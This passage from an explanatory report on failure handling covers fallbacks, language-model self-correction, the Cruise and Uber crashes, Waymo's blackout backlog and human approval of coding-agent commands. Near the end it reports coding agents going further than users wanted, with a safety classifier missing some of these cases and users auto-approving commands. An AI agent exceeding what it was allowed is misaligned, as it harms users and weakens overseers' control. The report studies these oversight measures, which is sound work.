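Paul and Nandy also tested five measures by deliberately introducing faults, a method called fault injection. They built a question-answering system with six components, including a document search, a language model and a set of tools. They introduced 23 faults, one for each kind in their classification, and ran each fault 100 times with and without each measure.

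| Measure | Effect | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | A failure spread to 0.4 components on average instead of 3.8 | Under 2 ms per request, plus 30 seconds of prepared responses after tripping |
| Quality gates, which score what passes between components | Caught 73% of silent degradation | 120 ms per request (median) |
| Isolation, which gives each component its own memory and connections | A failure affected 28% of simultaneous requests instead of 78% | 18% more peak memory |
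| Semantic validators, which check whether an output makes sense for the request | Caught 81% of errors that had passed format checks | 80–150 ms |
| Typed interfaces, which enforce the form of data between components | 92% fewer failures where components exchange data | 5–15 ms per exchange |

Average recovery time was 28.7 minutes in a system with only unstructured monitoring and 8.4 minutes with three or more of these measures. But many teams already use retries with growing delays, and Paul and Nandy acknowledge that they didn't test what their measures would add to those. They also acknowledge that they used a single test system outside live operation, that the company incidents came from a few organisations, and that the open-source incidents came mostly from users of two frameworks.

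The detection rates are probably higher than a team would get for faults it hadn't thought of, because the researchers knew which faults they were going to introduce and chose measures to match. They also don't report how often the gates and validators rejected good outputs, which matters because a gate that rejected everything would catch 100% of silent degradation.

Where speed matters, Paul and Nandy recommend running the quality gates in the background, where they alert engineers without holding up the answer. This avoids the 120 ms delay and makes false alarms less harmful. Individual users would still get bad answers, but the team might find out about them in minutes instead of days.

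### Whether to have a fallback at all

Myllyaho and colleagues think that nearly every system should have some kind of fallback, but Amazon's engineers almost never use one. Jacob Gabrielson explains why in AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* (2019), which grew out of an internal document he wrote in 2006.

His main example is an outage of Amazon's shopping website in about 2001. The site had begun to show a delivery time beside each product. The database that held these times couldn't keep up with the site's traffic, so each web server kept a cache, a local store of recent answers. As a fallback, a server whose cache failed queried the database directly. This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at about the same time, every server queried the database, and the database locked up. The whole website went down, and so did Amazon's warehouses worldwide, because they used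 the same database. Without the fallback, customers would have seen product pages with no delivery times.

Gabrielson uses cases like this to argue against fallbacks. Engineers can't easily test a fallback, because the conditions that trigger it, such as many machines failing together, are hard to reproduce. A bug in it can go unnoticed for years, and by then its programmers may have forgotten how it works. Switching to the fallback also puts a sudden new load on the system just when something else has broken. And if the fallback were as good as the main method, the team would use it all the time. He prefers to spend the effort making the main method more reliable, or to send data to the machines before they need it so they can keep working through an interruption.

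Polleti, Del Sant and colleagues (2025) argue for backup models in *Hierarchical Fallback Architecture for High Risk Online Machine Learning Inference*. They work for Trustly, a company that handles payments directly from customers' bank accounts and uses a model to estimate the risk of fraud. Some of the model's inputs come from the customer's bank and are missing when the bank's system is down. Trustly therefore trains backup models that each do without one group of inputs. It can measure the accuracy of these models in advance, whereas nobody knows how the main model will behave with part of its data missing.

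Their design also includes retries. If the system must decide within 300 milliseconds and each attempt may take 100, three failed attempts use up all the time. The system can instead run a backup model alongside the main one, so its answer is ready if the main model is late. Doing this for every payment would waste computing power, so they suggest reserving it for large payments.

On a standard measure of how well a model picks out fraud, the worst of the ordinary backups scored about 9% lower than the main model. A last-resort model inside the payment software scored 58% lower, but it handles fewer than one payment in ten million. Polleti and colleagues did not compare losses with and without the backups, so their paper shows that the design is workable but not how much it saves. They also overstate the number of models a company might need. They give it as $N!$ for $N$ groups of inputs,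 but the number of ways to lose some of the groups and keep at least one is $2^N - 2$. Both formulas give 6 for three groups, but for five groups the correct number is 30, not 120.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, partly because they use "fallback" differently. For Gabrielson, a fallback is a different way of achieving the same result. Myllyaho and colleagues also count alerting a person, ignoring a bad result and showing a default, none of which is meant to achieve the same result. Leaving out the delivery times in 2001 would have been a fallback in this broader sense. AWS's own *Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies* recommends measures of this sort and lists Gabrielson's article as related reading.

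A few conditions answer most of Gabrielson's objections to backups that do try to achieve the same result. The most important is that the backup runs regularly. Gabrielson accepts this, and says that when a fallback is essential, Amazon uses it in live operation as often as possible. Google similarly recommends keeping a few servers close to overload so that the code for handling overload runs regularly. Trustly could meet this condition for its ordinary backups by sending them a small share of payments every day. Its last-resort model is the kind of rarely used code Gabrielson warns about, but the alternative at that point is to have no fraud check.

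The backup also needs enough capacity to serve everyone at once, and it shouldn't depend on whatever has just failed. A stored list of popular videos easily meets these requirements, but Amazon's database didn't. Engineers need to know how good the backup's answers are, and those answers have to be better than none, which is easier to achieve when recommending films than when deciding on loans. They also need an alert when the system starts using the backup and a count of how often it does.

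### Asking a model to correct itself

Developers of language models often use another kind of retry, self-correction, in which a model revises its own answer without new information such as a search result or test output. This is tempting because it needs no second model or labelled data.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that asking a model to review and correct its own answers often made them worse. GPT-4's accuracy on a sample of school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round, probably because the wrong options also looked plausible. Earlier studies had reported gains, but some had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. This kept the model from changing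 right answers, but a working system doesn't have the correct answers to check against.

Huang and colleagues also found that a poor first instruction can make self-correction look useful. On a writing task with set constraints, self-correction raised a model's score from 53% to 61.1%. With a clearer first instruction, the model scored 81.8% in a single call, and self-correction reduced this to 75.1%.

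Those models are long out of date, and later results are more mixed. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 models that anyone can download. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no questions about a text, for 10 of 28 on school mathematics, and for 9 of 26 on questions about cause and correlation. As noted earlier, revision has less to offer a model that starts out accurate, and a formula shows where the break-even point lies. If the model is right with probability $a$, and revision corrects a share $r$ of its wrong answers and spoils a share $s$ of its right ones, accuracy changes by

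$$\Delta = (1 - a)\,r - a\,s$$

so revision helps only if $a$ is below $r/(r+s)$. A small Llama model corrected 35% of its wrong answers in mathematics and spoiled 19.1% of its right ones, which puts the break-even point at about 65%. Since it had started at only 17.4%, it gained 25.5 percentage points. A model with the same two rates that started at 90% would lose nearly 14 points. (The starting score is suspiciously low for school mathematics, so some of the gain may come from the test set-up rather than from better reasoning.)

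The benefit of revision also depends on the type of task. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* reports the largest gains on SAT problems, in which a model has to find values that make a logical formula true. These values are hard to find but easy to check. Revision removed about 66% of the errors on average across five models. On a mixed set of reasoning tasks, gains were also larger where answers were easier to verify. In a word game with no clearly right answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue about 99% of the time and scored worse. A team can look for this problem without labelled data by counting how often the second answer differs from the first.

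The wording of the request also matters. When Zhang tried five instructions on the yes-or-no questions, all of them lowered average accuracy, but a neutral request to double-check lowered it least, and pressing the model to change its answer made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites a study by Tsui in which models failed to correct errors in their own answers but corrected identical errors when the text appeared to come from someone else. This happened 64.5% of the time on average across 14 models. Starting a new session for the review may therefore help by keeping the model from treating the answer as its own.

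A system can revise only some of its answers, using a small statistical model, which Zhang calls a gate, to predict from the first answer whether revision is likely to help. For one Qwen model on the yes-or-no questions, revising every answer reduced accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only those the gate chose raised it to 86%. For another Qwen model on the questions about causes, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while using the gate left it at 56.1%. Zhang couldn't confirm that every gate was tested on data separate from the data used to tune it, and the study includes none of the leading commercial models. A team considering a gate should therefore compare it, on fresh data, with never revising and with always revising.

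## Emergency actions in automated vehicles

Designers give automated vehicles emergency actions, such as braking hard, slowing to a halt in the lane or pulling over, because a car whose driving system fails keeps moving until something stops it. Stopping can also be dangerous, so a car has no default as harmless as leaving a space empty on a website until somebody repairs the recommender.

These actions usually aim for a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state that an automated vehicle tries to reach when it cannot or should not continue its trip. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) warns that the name is misleading. The definition, in the industry document SAE J3016, requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, so the remaining risk need not be the lowest available. The document also states that it is not a safety standard.

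Two accidents show how an emergency action can go wrong. In San Francisco, a car moved when it should have stayed still. In Tempe, Arizona, designers worried about false alarms had designed the car to delay braking.

### The Cruise accident in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a woman started to cross the far side of the intersection against her signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and into the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car.

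Koopman reconstructed what happened next, using two reports that Cruise had commissioned, one by a law firm and one by engineering consultants. The times below are in seconds after the Cruise car hit her.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | The Cruise car's software loses track of her, and afterwards detects her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She enters the car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead, where immediate braking would still avoid her |
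| −0.25 | The software orders braking and steering, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software classifies the impact as a side collision |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, with the woman underneath |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's movement |
| 5.8 | The wheel slip triggers a degraded driving mode |
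| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, and she suffered severe injuries.

The car pulled over because its software misclassified the impact as a side collision. According to Cruise, it would otherwise have made an emergency stop. The software inferred the type of collision from where it had last tracked nearby objects, but by then it had mostly lost track of the woman, and the car's body hid much of her from its laser sensors. A map error also contributed, because the software didn't detect that the car was already in the outermost lane and didn't need to move over.

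The consultants found no hardware or software failure. The problem was that the pullover relied on the same picture of the surroundings that had just proved wrong. Any automatic action after a collision has this weakness, because the collision is a sign that the software may have misjudged something, and it can also leave a person where the sensors can't detect them properly.

The car had other evidence. It had braked because the software detected an unidentified obstacle and assumed it might be a person. A camera on the left side showed her lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them without identifying or tracking them. But neither a person nor the software had to establish what had happened to the obstacle before the car pulled over.

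A different measure, degraded mode, stopped the car. This mode doesn't need to recognise a pedestrian because it responds when the car fails to move as commanded, which in this case it detected from a spinning wheel. Without this mode, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. Even so, five seconds passed between the first wheel spin and the final stop, partly because, as Koopman points out, the "immediate stop" this mode is said to trigger is actually gradual.

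Cruise commissioned both reports while trying to regain the trust of regulators, and parts of the technical one are redacted. Koopman advises readers to assume that the reports present the company as favorably as possible. Their admissions are therefore more credible, including the consultants' statement that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

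### Why a pullover seemed sensible

Before the accident, Cruise's cars had often stopped in San Francisco's streets, blocking traffic and emergency crews, and the city had complained. Koopman suggests that this criticism pushed the designers towards moving a car out of the way quickly. The motive is his inference, but the reasoning would have been sound in many situations. A car that stops in a traffic lane because a sensor has failed can delay an ambulance or cause another crash, and there is usually nobody under the car who would be hurt if it moved.

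A simple comparison shows where the reasoning breaks down. Let $D$ be the loss from leaving the car where it is until someone has checked, $H$ the harm from driving off with a person trapped, and $q$ the probability that a person is trapped. Moving at once has the lower expected loss only if

$$q < \frac{D}{H}$$

If blocking the lane costs \$200 and dragging someone does \$5 million of harm (both figures are invented), the car should move only if the probability of dragging someone is below one in 25,000. The probability may well be lower after a sensor failure on a clear road, but it is far higher after the car has hit something its software classified as a possible person. Pulling over can therefore reduce the expected loss in the first case and greatly increase it in the second.

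Staying still can also be the wrong response. Keeping the Cruise car still would have prevented the dragging, but freezing every control caused the accident in the chemical reactor that Leveson described. Stopping also caused problems for Waymo's driverless cars during a blackout in San Francisco, which the next section covers.

### What the recall changed

In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 driverless cars. *Investigation* (2025), a summary by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, says the defect made cars pull over after certain collisions when they should have stayed put, such as a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. Cruise said the new software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October.

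The recall kept the pullover but narrowed the conditions for using it, which fits the comparison above. The recall dealt only with the car's behaviour after a collision, but Koopman also criticises its behaviour beforehand. While the woman was crossing its lane, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because the software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. It also did not brake when braking would have avoided the collision.

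NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, after Cruise had ended its business operations. The agency's summary has no figures on how often the updated cars would have blocked a lane needlessly, so the extent of this side effect of the correction is unknown.

### The Uber accident in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own automated driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The main account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency.

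Uber's system included a feature called action suppression, which delayed emergency braking for one second. The delay applied whenever avoiding a collision would take a deceleration of more than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g) or a change in deceleration (jerk) of more than 5 metres per second cubed. Uber added it because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the system checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take control, but the system did not warn them when the delay began.

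If the danger remained after one second, the system braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this would prevent the collision. If it was too late for that, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually instead of braking hard to make the collision less severe.

This is what the system recorded before the impact:

| Seconds before impact | Speed | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
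| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | Detected the woman by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | about 45 mph | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | Classified her as a bicycle, outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | Returned to "other", partly in the car's path, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | Classified her as a bicycle fully in the car's path, recognised an emergency and began the one-second delay |
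| 0.2 | 40.5 mph | Ended the delay, sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph.

The system detected the woman 4.4 seconds before it recognised an emergency. It lost most of that time because it kept reclassifying her and discarded its record of her movements each time. It also made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

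### How much difference the delay made

Removing only the delay would probably not have saved her. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the system had already calculated that it couldn't avoid the collision within its braking limits. Its rule for that case was to sound the alert and slow gradually instead of braking hard, so without the delay it would have done the same thing one second earlier.

The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of what hard braking could have achieved. The car covered about 22 metres in the last 1.2 seconds. If a car travelling at speed $v$ brakes with a constant deceleration $a$ over a distance $s$, and doesn't stop first, its speed at the end is

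$$v_{\text{impact}} = \sqrt{v^2 - 2as}$$

With $v = 19.3$ metres per second (43.2 mph) and $a = 7$, this gives just under 18 mph. But Uber's limit on jerk meant that the system needed about 1.4 seconds to build up to full braking from none, longer than the time it had left. Allowing for that changes the result considerably:

| Response 1.2 seconds before impact | Approximate speed at impact |
|---|---|
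| What happened | 39 mph |
| Brake at once, within Uber's limits at the time | 30–35 mph |
| Brake at once, with the higher jerk limit Uber adopted later | 22 mph |
| Reach 0.71 g instantly | just under 18 mph |

These figures ignore any brake lag and the chance that a slower car would have given her time to get out of the way. They suggest that the delay, the limit on jerk and the rule against braking merely to soften an impact all mattered, and that correcting only one would have made little difference.

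The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing an action "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system still under development, where false alarms are expected. But it objected to combining this delay with not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable, and concluded that the combination had increased the risk of testing on public roads.

### The protection that Uber switched off

Whenever Uber's system was driving the Volvo, it disabled the car's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber and Volvo regarded the two systems as incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's.

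Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with the factory system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But in physical tests at a British research centre, the factory system also avoided a crash dummy or greatly reduced the speed of impact.

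Uber's replacement was therefore weaker in some respects than the factory braking it displaced. Uber needed to compare its system with that braking as well as with no braking at all. The conflict between the two systems also proved solvable. After the accident, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which braking command should take priority.

Uber also removed action suppression, by shortening the delay in stages while watching for side effects, and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash. It reported no increase in false alarms. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop and had improved how the system predicted people's movements, so the result may not hold for the old system at 45 mph.

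### Who and what the board held responsible

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than the braking design, as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show during the trip, and she looked down from about six seconds before the impact until one second before it. The board estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

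The board listed three failures by Uber as contributing factors: it assessed risk poorly, supervised its operators weakly and did not guard against their becoming inattentive. The board traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one about five months before the crash, and it rarely checked video from the cameras facing operators. The board also cited the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

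However, the design of the delay and the operator's inattention are connected. Uber could justify delaying braking only by assuming that a person would act in the meantime. Any weakness in the operator's supervision therefore made emergency braking less reliable.

### When to wait and when to act

Both designs had to specify how long the car would wait for better information before acting, and the two waiting times were nearly the reverse of what was needed. The Cruise car had stopped, so waiting would only have blocked a lane, but it moved again after a twentieth of a second. Its remote assistance staff were connected within five seconds of the impact, when the pullover was already under way. The Uber car was travelling at about 19 metres per second, and its system waited a full second.

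Koopman recommends a short wait for remote assistance after any collision. He would also forbid a car to move until the position of every vulnerable road user is clear, including anyone who might be underneath. This strict rule would leave more cars standing in the road, but it rightly requires evidence that it is safe to move. The wait alone might not be enough. Cruise's staff first recorded the accident as a minor collision, based on information from the remote assistance centre, even though workers there had seen the woman on the car's bonnet.

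A moving car can begin braking moderately while its software checks a hazard, instead of waiting for the result. If it brakes at 3 metres per second squared, it is about 7 mph slower after one second, and if the alarm was false, the driver behind has had to cope with moderate braking instead of an emergency stop. The system can also alert the operator at the start of the check, when there may still be time to respond. Both steps make false alarms less harmful while keeping some of the protection, though false alarms still occur.

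### Unnecessary automatic braking

Uber had reason to worry about false alarms. Cars and trucks with automatic emergency braking sometimes brake when there is no hazard, which can injure people inside or cause a rear-end collision.

*Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo*, in the trucking magazine Land Line, reports that Paccar recalled more than 6,000 Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks in November 2026 because their radar software wasn't saving its settings. The software went back to a default that placed the radar too far to the left, so a truck could brake for slow or stationary objects in the next lane. Paccar had received eight reports and knew of no injuries. It estimated that 0.1% of the trucks had the defect. That would be only about six trucks, so the estimate looks low unless some trucks produced more than one report.

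The same article describes a more serious investigation that NHTSA opened in 2023 into Freightliner and Western Star trucks. Among hundreds of reports of false braking, 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death. The reports do not establish that the braking caused the harm and, like Perrow's examples, they leave out the accidents that the systems prevented.

NHTSA opened an investigation into nearly 695,000 Teslas in 2022 after around 300 complaints of sudden slowing, according to Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026). After Tesla changed its software, reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 before the agency closed the case, citing a low demonstrated risk. *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026) explains that the slowing, typically by 10 to 20 mph, came from cruise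 control and driver assistance, not from emergency braking. The drop in incidents therefore doesn't show that a manufacturer can reduce false emergency braking as easily without missing real hazards.

American regulators now face this trade-off in setting a national standard. In 2024, NHTSA issued a rule requiring new passenger vehicles to have automatic emergency braking that activates at up to 90 mph from September 2029. In November 2026, it proposed moving the deadline for major manufacturers to September 2031 (NHTSA, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). The agency's main reason was missed hazards, since 2025 models did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light in preliminary tests. It also asked for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected braking.

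The two problems are linked. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so a car braking at 0.71 g needs about 29 metres to stop from 45 mph and about 116 metres from 90 mph. To avoid a collision at the higher speed, the system has to start braking when the object is four times as far away and harder to identify. It will therefore raise more false alarms unless it recognises objects better.

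Waiting for better systems can also put people at risk. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which calls the proposal "an unnecessary delay" that endangers road users. Almost all new light vehicles already have some form of automatic braking, so the proposal would postpone only the stricter requirements. The net effect depends on how many crashes those requirements would prevent in two years and how many false activations they would add. NHTSA is still collecting figures on false activations.

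## Handing decisions to people

Koopman's advice that a car should wait for remote assistance after a collision helps only if somebody answers quickly, understands the situation and can do something about it. A clerk who checks invoices or a programmer who approves an AI agent's commands helps only under the same conditions. People have knowledge that a model lacks, but they are slow, easily bored and limited in number.

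### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs five things to prevent a failure:

- Time. The answer has to arrive while it can still change the outcome. Cruise's remote staff were connected too late to prevent the pullover.
- Information. A clerk who sees the scanned invoice can correct a misread amount. A clerk who sees only the model's figure can't.
- Attention. The reviewer has to examine each case properly, even after dozens of routine ones. Uber's braking delay relied on an operator who wasn't watching the road.
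- Authority. The reviewer must be able to change the decision, and the system must obey.
- Spare capacity. There have to be enough reviewers for the busiest hour, not just for an average one.

Designers probably take attention and spare capacity for granted more often than the other requirements, because a demonstration rarely shows that they are missing. A team trying out a review screen usually has a fresh reviewer handle one case at a time. The team learns whether she has the time, information and authority to deal with that case, but not how carefully she will read her sixtieth or what happens when 600 arrive together.

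Designers may also limit people's authority on purpose. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, employs remote staff who advise its cars but don't drive them. The cars can reject this advice, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a special response team in the United States could move a stopped car. This protects passengers from a remote worker's mistake, but most of the staff can't move a car that rejects their advice.

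### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly one-third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes, though, a car sent remote staff a request to confirm that it could go, and waited for an answer.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also says a spike in requests created a backlog, causing delays that added to the congestion. The company had introduced the confirmations "out of an abundance of caution" when it had far fewer cars, and says they had worked during smaller outages.

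Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Some signals were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. Requests began to far exceed their usual number at about 5 PM. At 5:46 PM, San Francisco's mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire truck, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 PM.

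According to the filing, 829 cars were in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In more than 96% of these stops, the car then drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes the total as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, about two per car. Waymo also says that ordinary traffic caused some of the stops.

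The harm to emergency services is a better measure of how serious the event was. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation. The city's emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to the company's hotline for first responders, and one caller waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The people best placed to say which cars to move first therefore had to wait to reach the company.

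Koopman told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure, because the company couldn't help so many cars at once. He said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars had trouble, which by Waymo's timeline would have been almost an hour earlier. He is right that the cars did what their designers intended, but the software's design also made them ask for help and wait, which produced more requests than the staff could handle.

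The law professor Bryant Walker Smith offered other possible explanations in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He speculated that the cars might have lost their wireless connection or rejected the advice they received, and that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could have made the delays longer than the staff shortage alone would have. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that the cars did lose contact when the mobile network failed. If Waymo is right about the backlog, lost contact can't be the only cause, since staff must have received those requests, but both problems could have occurred.

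### How a backlog grows

The following figures are invented and are not Waymo's. Suppose 20 operators each handle two requests a minute, so that together they can clear 40. If requests arrive at 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and at 40 a minute a new one takes 15 minutes to reach an operator. In general, if requests arrive at a rate $\lambda$ and the operators clear them at a lower rate $\mu$, the wait for a new request after time $t$ is

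$$W = \frac{(\lambda - \mu)\,t}{\mu}$$

The delays continue after the surge ends. If requests fall back to 30 a minute, the operators can reduce the backlog by only 10 a minute, so they need another hour to clear it.

In a real fleet, a waiting car doesn't send new requests about other intersections, so the backlog can't exceed the number of cars. But a waiting car may block cars behind it, which then need help too. Smith noticed in pictures of the blackout that some Waymo cars were blocking others, so operators might have had to free particular cars first.

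Before the surge, 20 operators would have looked like plenty. With an average of 30 requests a minute, they would be busy three-quarters of the time. If many cars asked for help independently, random variation would bring 60 or more requests in a single minute only about once in two years, and practically never for half an hour. A designer who used these figures could reasonably conclude that more staff would waste money.

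The calculation fails in a blackout because the requests are no longer independent. One event makes cars all over the city send the same request, just as one software fault shut down both of Ariane 5's guidance units. The designer needs to separately estimate the load from a blackout, an earthquake or a faulty software update, because averages from ordinary days are of very little use in predicting it.

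For the same reason, a ratio of staff to cars can't show whether there are enough staff. Waymo's *advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) gives about 70 agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That many agents may be more than enough if the cars rarely need help, but far too few if hundreds need it at once.

In the invented example, the company could keep up with the surge by having 30 operators instead of 20, or by cutting requests by a third. Waymo's software change reduces requests. Staff can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and lets them cross dark intersections with fewer confirmations. One decision then replaces hundreds of nearly identical ones. But a wrong decision affects every car in the region, and a car may no longer request confirmation at an intersection that really is unusual. Waymo has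 also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that its staff can respond sooner.

### What changed in 2026

Waymo argued in its January filing that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission's current rule-making to address. But Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, called for rules requiring backup remote operations, and both she and Koopman wanted additional permit requirements for large fleets, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. In March, Senator Markey's office (2026) published an investigation that found a "patchwork of safety practices" in remote assistance across the industry. Markey asked NHTSA to look into it, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

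California acted first, adopting rules in April that require companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds and to direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The rules also set standards for remote staff and let the DMV limit fleet sizes. Some provisions take effect later. In the invented queue above, the wait passes 30 seconds just one minute into the surge, so to meet the 30-second limit, a company should probably give emergency callers their own staff.

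Waymo told a city hearing in March that it had given its hotline staff more training and created a system for deciding which problems to handle first. It would not say when it would have more capacity, according to SFCTA. On 4 July, Waymo cars again contributed to gridlock, this time around the city's fireworks. The mayor then asked the state for tougher rules, citing reports that the manual overrides for public safety workers "did not work as designed" (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). If so, those workers were given authority over the cars but could not rely on being able to use it.

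In August, the state commission still approved Waymo service across the rest of the Bay Area and other parts of California (Maxwell, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*, 2026). In November, the DMV ordered Waymo off the state's freeways after incidents in construction zones, which were a separate problem (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). A day later, Waymo paused service in San Francisco after its cars blocked flooded streets. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Engadget, 2026) describes several cases.

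The following week, the company paused service across the Bay Area before forecast storms arrived, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Pausing early prevents a surge instead of reacting to one, but it also leaves passengers without rides. Smith told ABC7 San Francisco that keeping the cars off the streets might make sense for a particular event but couldn't be a permanent solution, because people such as emergency room technicians still have to get to work.

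### What people approve

Even when there are enough reviewers, they may not look closely. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's proposal with too little checking. Alarm fatigue is the tendency to stop responding to warnings after many false alarms.

Many coding agents ask a programmer for permission before running commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the company's coding agent accepted 93% of these requests, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them.

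The 2026 article also describes a controlled experiment, which is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew it was a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the original in a permission request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Across all testers, the refusal rate was about 17% when the dangerous command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

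The decline is consistent with alarm fatigue, although testers who got through 50 requests may also have been hastier than the others. But fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session. So shorter shifts or more breaks would not be enough.

Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a classifier decides whether each command may run. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, and the testers caught only six of the 116 it missed. Asking a person to approve every command that the classifier let through would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6% and interrupted the programmer constantly.

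Anthropic sells the product and used the experiment to justify making auto mode the default. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful, and the comparison doesn't include how many harmless commands each side refused. In the earlier article, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent went further than its user wanted. Anthropic called replacing careful manual approval with the classifier "arguably a regression" in that article, and it still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. The experiment is strong evidence against relying on routine approval, but much weaker evidence about how an expert handles a few important decisions.

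Frequent requests for approval can also lead people to bypass them. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of its command-line version had written a rule to approve some commands automatically, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to let almost anything run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. A design that relies on a person approving each command may therefore lack that check for many users.

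### When review is worth having

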